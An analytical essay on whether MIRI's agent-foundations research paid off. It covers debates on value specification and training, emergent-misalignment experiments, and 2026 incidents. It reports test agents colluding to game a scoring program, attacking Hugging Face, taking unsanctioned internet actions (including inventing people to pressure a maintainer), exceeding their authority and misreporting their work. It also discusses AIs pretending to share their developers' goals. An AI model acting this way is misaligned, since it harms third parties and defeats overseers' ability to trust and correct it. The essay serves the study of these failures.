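By 2017 MIRI had published enough mathematics for outsiders to judge. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this work, but ended up with a simple one. The argument is that at some point people will be unable to correct an advanced AI. If its designers have no satisfactory account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even small ones are likely to be catastrophic. On this argument, they should work out that account first.

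Dewey agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's research would prevent those mistakes. He gave rough probabilities for three questions.

He tentatively put the chance that the work would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped for a much larger benefit. Real systems might also be unable to approximate the ideal without losing the properties that made it attractive. Even if somebody could describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the description might not help anyone predict how the network would fail.

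Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Dewey didn't divide the figure up, but some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose there was a 40% chance of a very different kind of AI, and that the mathematics had a 50% chance of applying to it but only a 10% chance of applying to AI like that of 2017:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

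The most capable systems are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent. If this lowers the chance of a very different kind of AI to 10%, the result is:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

On these assumptions, the success of deep learning would cut the original estimate almost in half without anyone finding an error in the mathematics.

Dewey next estimated a chance of about 20% that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, if it reached maturity and they did relatively little other alignment research. He based this on his doubts about whether the work would apply and on AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm for it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five MIRI papers. The reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical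 work, though Open Philanthropy called this conclusion "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

Outsiders could have disliked the papers because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. Dewey believed something like this had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which a few philosophers he trusted rated very highly but the rest of the profession mostly ignored. He didn't think the computer scientists had misunderstood the papers, though, because they had described them accurately and some had found one of them novel and impressive. Ngo has since complained that Dewey deferred to the taste of people who did not yet take the danger seriously. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the professors, but Dewey gave most weight to the technical advisers, who he thought understood why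 alignment mattered.

His final figure, which he considered the relevant one for decisions, was about 10%. It took into account that other researchers might solve the problem first. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If such an approach worked, MIRI's mathematics would add little. He relied heavily on Christiano's writing for this step, and Christiano and Amodei were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy at the time. The advisers' opinion and the promise of the alternative therefore weren't fully independent evidence against MIRI.

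Dewey didn't calculate the 10% with a formula. If the mathematics mattered only when the other approaches failed, and the two questions were independent, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. He was reluctant to give a very low number because he respected MIRI's researchers, who were much more optimistic than he was. But the 10% applies only if the research matures. If the chance of that were one in three, the probability that the work would help significantly would be about 3%.

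He still wanted to fund some of it, because hardly anyone else would do the work if MIRI stopped. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the research was more useful than it looked. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, up from $500,000 the year before.

Nate Soares replied for MIRI in the comments. He said Dewey had summarised the case decently but had exaggerated how fragile AI designs were. Soares didn't expect AGI software to be free of bugs or provably safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work, or one so obviously misaligned that its developers wouldn't use it. He worried instead about mistakes that look small early on and are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its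 length. Decades later, this choice was still a major source of security flaws.

Dewey expected early failures to warn researchers if they needed the mathematics after all. Soares also thought a careful team would often notice that its system was misaligned, but feared that by then the team wouldn't be able to find a solution in a reasonable time. The remaining disagreement is largely about how long the theory takes to develop and how much warning people will get.

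Soares also said that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world has to deal with it, and that MIRI didn't choose its problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. In his view, AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, and the theories of Turing, Shannon and Bayes were better examples of what MIRI wanted. Those examples show that basic theory can be extremely useful, but they are among the most successful theories ever, so we can infer little from them about a new theory's odds of success.

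Another commenter thought Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems. For example, Solomonoff induction has reliability problems like those of machine learning. If he was right, solving one of these shared problems could be useful however people build AI.

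### Four arguments for the mathematics

Dewey had trouble pinning down MIRI's case partly because its supporters were making different ones. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four:

- **Incidental utility.** The research improves our understanding of some topics that matter for safety. Wei Dai argued, for example, that decision theory helps people see how an AI's flawed way of making decisions could cause harm. This argument doesn't claim that the research is better than the alternatives.
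- **Deconfusion.** Researchers are confused about basic ideas such as agency, and have little hope of aligning advanced AI until they understand them better. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics. An incomplete theory might be enough.
- **Precise specification.** Researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its designers know how it reasons.
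- **Prediction.** Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one whose inner workings nobody understands.

Rice and Manheim express the difference between precise specification and prediction in logical notation. Let *P(x)* mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system *x* will act. Precise specification requires a theory for which *P(x)* is true of at least one system (∃*x P(x)*), while prediction requires it to be true of every system (∀*x P(x)*).

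The success of deep learning hurts research on precise specification the most. A theory for building one well-understood AI is useful only if somebody builds that AI, and the leading companies are building something else. MIRI's staff have said that they didn't think people could align deep learning systems, so they looked for a kind of AI that would be easier to align. They expected to fail but thought the attempt worthwhile. In their view, deep learning's success made an alternative more necessary, but it also gave developers less reason to adopt one.

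In principle, the prediction argument still applies, because a theory that covers every agent would also cover trained neural networks. Researchers now have plenty of networks on which to test such a theory. But no such theory exists, and Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument. The argument's main supporter was John Wentworth, a theorist who compared his goal to statistical mechanics. Physicists could calculate how a gas behaves from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. Shah doubts that theories of rationality will ever be precise enough to support several further layers of reasoning, and Christiano has suggested that good reasoning may just be messy.

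A weaker form of the deconfusion argument still applies. People can be as confused about the goals of a trained network as about those of a hand-written program, and clearer concepts would help with both. The claim that nobody can align AI without this particular research is much harder to defend. Ngo argued in 2020 that safety work on machine learning also makes people less confused. Shah objected that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a real system to help with its alignment.

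The incidental utility argument is almost unaffected if AI is built in a different way, because its claim is so modest. To justify making agent foundations a top priority, supporters would also have to show that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. Dewey's reduction from 20% to 10% depends on the same comparison between the two kinds of research.

### What other researchers took up

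AI researchers were much more interested in some of MIRI's other ideas. Dewey noted that researchers at CHAI, a research centre associated with Stuart Russell, were publishing papers on how to specify what people value and on corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. The 2013 puzzle about the agent that stacks red blocks and protects its off switch is about corrigibility, and it applies just as much to a trained network as to a hand-written program.

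The problem of misspecified objectives carried over for the same reason. Soares described a system whose objective matches what its designers want while the system is weak, but not once it becomes more capable. Both a formula written by the designers and training with human ratings can reward the wrong thing. The problem of instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, also carried over, since these goals help an agent achieve almost any other goal.

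Early Friendly AI writers often imagined that designers would write a utility function and the AI would then pursue it. That part of the picture needed to change, because training doesn't install a goal so directly, and a network can learn to pursue something other than the objective it was trained on. Ngo credits the early alignment community with this insight too. This possibility makes the problem of misspecified objectives harder, because the network might not adopt even a perfect training objective.

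The proposed solutions have carried over less well, with little visible effect on how companies train or test AI. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators produced a formal method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, a new decision theory, and proofs about how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. Some of this may still be excellent mathematics or philosophy. Dewey was fairly sure that the decision theory was a significant advance for philosophers, and a logic professor told Ngo that a 2013 result on probability and truth belonged in every logic textbook.

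Some of the people who produced this research see no reason to expect it to apply to AI built in a different way. One early contributor, whose main result the paper on cooperating programs cites, said in 2026 that agent foundations had little connection to aligning the AI now under development. He described it as an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and said he didn't want to oversell it.

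Ngo disagrees. He dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, then took it up around 2024, so he has a stake in its reputation. In August 2026 he argued that it was the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at deep scientific understanding. Techniques that work on present systems may fail on far more capable ones, but the best scientific theories remain true far outside the conditions in which they were discovered. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his complaint that the field is repeating old mistakes, including doing alignment research that closely resembles work on making AI more capable.

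A critic replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and that studying human minds would be more relevant. A defender answered that motion looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, as did life before Darwin. That is true, but some subjects have stayed complicated, and nobody can tell in advance whether intelligence will too.

The participants also disagreed about what the history of the steam engine implies. One pointed out that working engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, which suggests that engineers have to build something before scientists can explain it. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's earlier discoveries about heat. But Black experimented on real materials, and MIRI's theorists had nothing comparable to study when they began. Researchers now have powerful networks to study,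 which makes a theory of agency more likely, but mainly one that starts from those networks.

Ngo's case best supports looking for theories that apply to many kinds of AI. It doesn't show that MIRI's existing results are such theories, and he acknowledges that later researchers haven't yet built on some of the work he admires most.

MIRI now does little of this research. Technical work was its main activity until about 2022, and one of its employees says an ambitious project in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing. MIRI has since concentrated on warning the public about superintelligence and drafting international agreements to stop anyone from building it. At the end of 2025 it was still supporting a small amount of technical alignment research.

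Other researchers study related questions with more attention to how networks learn. Some study the mathematics of learning, and others use diagrams of cause and effect to define what makes a system an agent, work that Ngo counts as agent foundations. A researcher who finds all these approaches promising said in 2026 that none was ready for use in real AI systems.

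## Is the research still needed if AI understands human values?

Friendly AI researchers expected human values to be very hard to convey to a machine, no matter how people built it. If the researchers were wrong, much of their work may have addressed a problem that deep learning has since solved.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until it gets an outcome its owner has specified. The owner can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, and the chance of ending up with an outcome is then proportional to:

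P(*outcome*) × (1 − P(*reset* | *outcome*))

Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some made-up numbers show how this happens. A rescue by firefighters might have a 1 in 10 chance of happening by itself, but because it moves her only a short distance, the reset probability is 99.99%. An explosion has a chance of only 1 in 10,000, but it throws her so far that the reset probability is 10%:

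- Rescue: 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001
- Explosion: 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009

The explosion is now nine times as likely as the rescue. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You also care about her health, her state of mind and any harm the rescue does to other people, and every condition you add still leaves something out. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

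The Outcome Pump doesn't understand anything, so the story shows how hard it is to write down a complete goal. A machine that learns from examples might not need one. Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in *Magical Categories* (2008), responding to a critic who expected advanced AI to recognise human happiness better than people do and never confuse it with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered that learning from labelled photographs which new ones count as smiles is harder than telling two photographs apart, which is trivial because their pixels differ.

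### Barnett's argument

By 2023 the language model GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, and some people thought MIRI should become more optimistic as a result. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made the most careful version of this case. Barnett is also one of the three critics who later complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacked evidence. His argument has three steps:

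1. MIRI treated "value identification" as a major difficulty. This means producing an explicit function that can tell people how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person could.
2. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. It usually gives a reasonable answer when someone asks whether an outcome is good, and it generally does what users mean instead of what they literally said.
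3. This part of the problem was therefore easier than MIRI had forecast, and MIRI should think alignment somewhat easier than it did before.

Barnett thought the important change was that people could now ask a model for its judgement and get a usable answer. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer, which would make it useless for judging outcomes. He wasn't claiming that MIRI had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

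He guessed that MIRI had misjudged the timing. If AI learned to understand language only just before it became superintelligent, people would have no time to use that ability for safety. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

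### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to build all of it into the AI's goals. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings if it could work at all, but bearings were never the main obstacle.

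One defender of MIRI's view argued that it should be harder to teach an AI the right goals than to teach it true beliefs. If an AI has false beliefs about chemistry, it makes bad predictions and training corrects it, but an AI with the wrong goals may predict just as well as one with the right goals. A critic answered that developers choose what training penalises, so they can penalise bad behaviour as directly as bad predictions. The defender then imagined an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and believes that the best way to do so is to please its developers. This AI would behave well throughout training, so its developers would have no bad behaviour to penalise.

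This is the hardest part of the dispute to settle, because an AI that shares its developers' goals and one that only pretends to can give identical answers. But the defender's example also assumes that training gives an AI a long-term goal of its own, which Barnett's critics would have to show separately.

Soares objected to the second step of Barnett's argument as well. He thought good answers to everyday dilemmas were a poor guide to what remains good when a superintelligence pursues it. Suppose a judge is right about nearly everything, but one plan in a million is a disaster that it mistakenly rates above every good plan. An AI that considers 100 plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a disaster. If it considers ten million plans, the chance is:

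1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If the AI carries out the plan with the highest rating, it will almost certainly choose a disastrous one. Whether the judge is safe enough therefore depends on how the AI uses its ratings.

Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than people have. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay had asked only for the judgements that "you would make". That reading is fair, but people with ordinary judgement don't choose among ten million plans. Soares thought that sufficiently careful people could find goals worth giving to a superintelligence, at least indirectly, by describing how the AI should work out what they would want.

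When Barnett asked what humans could do that models still couldn't do by 2028, Soares suggested training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with such indirect methods by itself. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability they were arguing about, so the exchange didn't produce a good test.

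Other participants argued about how useful a separate moral adviser would be. A programmer can write a few lines of code that tell an AI to ask GPT-4 what is good. One participant answered that it is equally easy to tell the AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. Another replied that a person on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the AI and share all its knowledge. Developers now build agents in roughly this way, with one network that both judges and acts. This makes it easier to connect moral judgement to action than with a separate adviser, but the network can still act against its own stated judgement.

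### Which reading do the earlier texts support?

MIRI is right that it never expected an AI's understanding of human values to be enough. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Soares argued that even a machine that could work out what its designers intended would not necessarily act on it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky likewise said the most important issue was building superintelligences that want good outcomes.

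But Barnett is right that MIRI also considered it hard to specify the goal. Taylor (2016), in a research proposal with Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers, named two major obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective function, and preventing harm when the objective doesn't quite match what the designers intended. Both are different from the problem of getting an AI to adopt a correctly specified objective.

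In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. He said most of the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and correctly connecting the AI's choice of actions to what that process produces. This supports Barnett's view that MIRI expected both parts to be hard.

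The title of Bensinger's 2013 essay describes a genie that knows what you want but doesn't care, which sounds like MIRI's present position. But Barnett points out that this genie does care about the goal its programmers gave it, and the trouble is that they gave it the wrong one. Bensinger also argued that programmers have to write the first version's goal before the AI is smart enough to help them, and that by the time it understands human values, it no longer has a reason to change its goal. Language models have reversed this order by understanding ordinary human values before anyone has built a superintelligence.

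The strongest evidence for MIRI comes from the 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, where Yudkowsky said that getting the rule for an AI's goals right was only a tenth of the work. He therefore can't have invented this low estimate in response to GPT-4. If he was right, even a complete solution to value identification would leave most of the problem unsolved. But he assigned the other nine tenths to building an AI whose goals survive repeated self-modification. That assumes a particular technical route, so we can't use his estimate to judge how much work remains for a trained network.

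In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay saying that its example, the Outcome Pump, was not about AI and that he had never doubted a superintelligence could understand human values. The Outcome Pump is not an AI, but he also wrote in the note that the essay bears on how complicated a superintelligence's goals would have to be, so readers were right to apply it to AI.

The texts support a forecast of two difficulties, the first of which has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. One reviewer of Barnett's post recalled that in 2007 people on LessWrong thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely before superintelligence arrived, so they looked for alternatives such as corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. On this account, the mistaken forecast affected what people studied, although corrigibility is useful even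 if the forecast was wrong.

### How much can training influence an AI's motives?

Barnett left open whether developers can make an AI act on human values. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that training gives them much more influence over this than Yudkowsky allows. Pope was replying to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had said AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%.

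He mainly criticized the comparison with evolution that Soares had also used. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but we ended up wanting things like sex and ice cream. Yudkowsky inferred that training an AI for one thing will produce an AI that wants another.

Pope replied that evolution and training work at different levels. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then acquires values by learning from their surroundings. Gradient descent directly changes the network's weights, which store whatever an AI has learned, including any values. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it, whereas a language model has plenty of concepts of human values for training to work on.

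On this account, people want ice cream because evolution gave them a taste for sugar and fat, and they enjoyed ice cream when they tried it. Pope's lesson for AI developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He granted that this isn't easy, since developers often use a second, trained model to give out the rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards.

Pope also thought that human values might be easier to teach than a much simpler goal. Yudkowsky had challenged developers to make an AI that could copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. Pope answered that hardly any text shows people duplicating strawberries, but a vast amount shows people acting on human values. He also pointed to training data in reply to the argument that a mind picked at random would probably be unfriendly. Developers don't pick minds at random, he argued, and networks that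 learn from similar human text should end up fairly similar.

Pope also argued that a system trained to predict text need not want to predict text. Water flows to the lowest point it can reach, but it doesn't dig a hole to get lower. Similarly, a language model can be very good at prediction without trying to make the world more predictable.

He makes a good case that we can learn little about AI training from evolution. This removes a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that training will work. The AI that secretly wants digits of pi is still a problem, because its developers would be rewarding good actions but giving it the wrong motive.

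A commenter on Barnett's post explained why better understanding may not help with this. Suppose training favours simple goals, weighting each goal by 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe it, as in Solomonoff induction. If human values take 60 bits and some unwanted goal takes 50, the unwanted goal is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. An AI that knows more about the world can describe both goals in fewer bits. If they now take 40 and 30 bits, the unwanted goal is still 1,024 times as likely.

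The answer therefore depends on whether human values become simpler relative to the alternatives. Pope's point about human text is a reason to think they might, since the training data contain so many examples of them. Nobody can measure these lengths in a real network, so the calculation only shows what the two sides disagree about.

### What happens when a model learns to write bad code

Fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence about how precisely developers can control an AI's behaviour. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on computer code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this can make a model's answers broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, an effect researchers call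 emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. An affected model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful while giving worse answers to broader questions. Its refusals suggest that it hasn't simply forgotten what people consider harmful, which is some evidence that a model can keep its knowledge of human values while its behaviour gets worse.

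The effect isn't limited to code. Other researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They needed only a very small change to a network. A method called LoRA keeps the original weights *W* and adds a correction to them. In its smallest form, the correction is the product of two lists of numbers, *b* and *a*:

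*W*′ = *W* + *b a*ᵀ

A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, but this correction to it has only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers to learn. One such correction was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied from one test question to another. They could partly predict this variation from the network's internal activity on each question before the harmful fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning changed this activity in similar ways for the training examples and the test questions, which helps explain why the damage spreads. If these results hold up, developers may be able to tell in advance where a model is likely to go wrong.

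Both sides can find support in this. Pope said a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things, and the researchers did train their models on bad behaviour. They changed the models' general conduct easily, which fits his view that training has a lot of influence. But few people would have considered insecure code similar to opinions about power. Developers who don't know what a network will treat as similar can't aim their training very accurately, which is closer to Yudkowsky's worry.

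The researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, so their experiments don't measure how often ordinary training has this effect. But the experiments do show why a small mistake in the training data could matter. A developer who accidentally rewards flawed code might get a model that is worse in ways that testing its code would not reveal.

Changing the training procedure may prevent some of this. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one harmful dataset, but didn't find a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the narrow task equally well. Soligo and colleagues (2026) instead looked for ways to fine-tune a model without broad misalignment by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities *P* is from another set *Q*:

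KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ P(*x*) × log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*))

The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. If the original model gives a harmful answer to some question 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model gives one 20% of the time, the divergence is about 0.43, using natural logarithms. Penalizing this divergence pushes the fine-tuned model back towards the original's answers. The method is attractive if the original model behaved well, but it can't supply good motives the original lacked.

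### If the optimists are right

Barnett and Pope are both optimists, but their arguments have different implications for research. Suppose that a good outcome requires a good specification of human values, with probability *s*, and an AI that acts on it, with probability *a*. If these are independent, the chance of success is *s* × *a*. Take *a* to be 0.4, and suppose language models have raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.9:

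- Before: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- After: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

A project that would raise *a* by 0.1 would have added 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the chance of success before, and it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 now. If Barnett alone is right, research on making AI act on human values has become almost twice as valuable, because the AI is more likely to have a good specification to use.

If Pope is right too, *a* may already be 0.95, so any such project could add at most 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Researchers would have much less to do, but a 4.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe would still justify a serious effort. Pope's own 5% estimate implies that he doesn't consider the problem solved either.

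The kind of research needed would also change. Barnett thinks the complexity of human values now shows only that an AI should learn them, rather than have programmers write them out as a utility function. There would then be little reason to try writing one by hand. Researchers would have more reason to study how a network generalises from its training, whether it is only pretending to share human values, and whether its moral judgement stays reliable when a much more capable system searches for plans that the network would rate highly.

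A reader of Pope's essay pointed out that his argument assumes developers want a safe AI, and asked what would happen if someone deliberately rewarded an AI for bad actions. This danger is greater if Pope is right, because someone who wanted a harmful AI would have as much influence over its motives as anyone else.

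## Is the research worth doing for today's AI systems alone?

If superintelligence never arrives, or arrives too late for current research to affect it, alignment research would have to justify its cost by improving systems that people already use or soon will. This would require that those systems cause real problems by acting in ways nobody intended, and that the research reduces those problems.

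Researchers set up laboratory experiments such as the ones on insecure code to produce bad behaviour, so the results don't show how much trouble there is. Two incidents in July 2026 are better evidence because nobody had planned them, although both happened during tests.

### The July incidents

On 8 July OpenAI began a round of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

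The agents mainly wanted to know how the scoring program worked. Within hours they had found a way to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed the program would also check their methods and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face that would help them fool the program, and METR thinks this mattered more to them than stealing solutions. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

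Greenblatt adds, in a summary of the same title (2026), that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training produced this behaviour.

These agents were far from superintelligent, and their behaviour can be explained without a theory of takeoff. The minimal forecast is that capable AI may pursue something its developers didn't intend, and the attack is a well-documented case of this. A sceptic could still call it a security failure, because OpenAI had set impossible tasks and hadn't isolated the agents properly. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which is plausible, though it is the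 company's own judgement, made afterwards. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents were trying to do, and anyone who wants to give such agents more freedom has to change that too.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

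In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The 21% applies to AISI's test conditions, not to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Some of its instructions misled agents into thinking they could succeed only by going beyond the task. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But the misleading instructions don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. A second testing organisation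 disclosed similar cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It explained that this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Professional testers were already relying on alignment research to keep their experiments safe, and in this case it failed to do so.

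### The model OpenAI held back

In September alignment also became a commercial problem. On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to handle long, difficult tasks with little supervision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

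Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This helps explain the failure, since the persistence that customers want from an agent can also lead it to push past limits. AISI also named persistence as one cause of its July incident. A company that can't make a model persistent without making it push past limits has to choose between a model that gives up and one it can't trust, so there is an obvious market for research that solves this problem.

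It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is making progress. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in early September, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading of the model's later practice. But Mint also reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results could be right, because the tests differed. In that case, calling a model "better aligned" means little without specifying the test.

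OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company's claims for it, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), are about professional work, such as slides and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely. They don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the earlier model's tendency to exceed its authority. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, which makes training safer even if the models behave no better.

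At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt argued that developers would have their own reasons to get an AI's goals right. A company that gives up a planned release because of alignment tests is good evidence for his view. It also weakens the case for donations, since companies will pay for much of this work themselves. But their incentive is strongest where customers would notice the failure. Hugging Face and the maintainer in AISI's case weren't customers of the test that harmed or threatened them, so there is still a case for outside money, especially for independent testing.

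### Can researchers fix these failures?

The best-known success of alignment research is training from human feedback. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question by adding more questions. To make it answer, developers show people pairs of responses and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, which gives each response a score *r*. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is:

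P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores two points more than B, people should choose A about 88% of the time. The developers then train the original model to produce high-scoring responses.

Christiano, Amodei and others, who were interested in the safety of future AI, had tried this on simple simulated robots in 2017. One robot learned the backflip that Krakovna mentions. In 2022 OpenAI researchers used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year. The method has been useful to hundreds of millions of people whatever happens with superintelligence, although critics count this success against alignment research because it speeds up AI development.

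Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide newer evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to work on, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented facts, power seeking, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and compared results.

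Each problem had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 each method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the test results using the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0 of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring another. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

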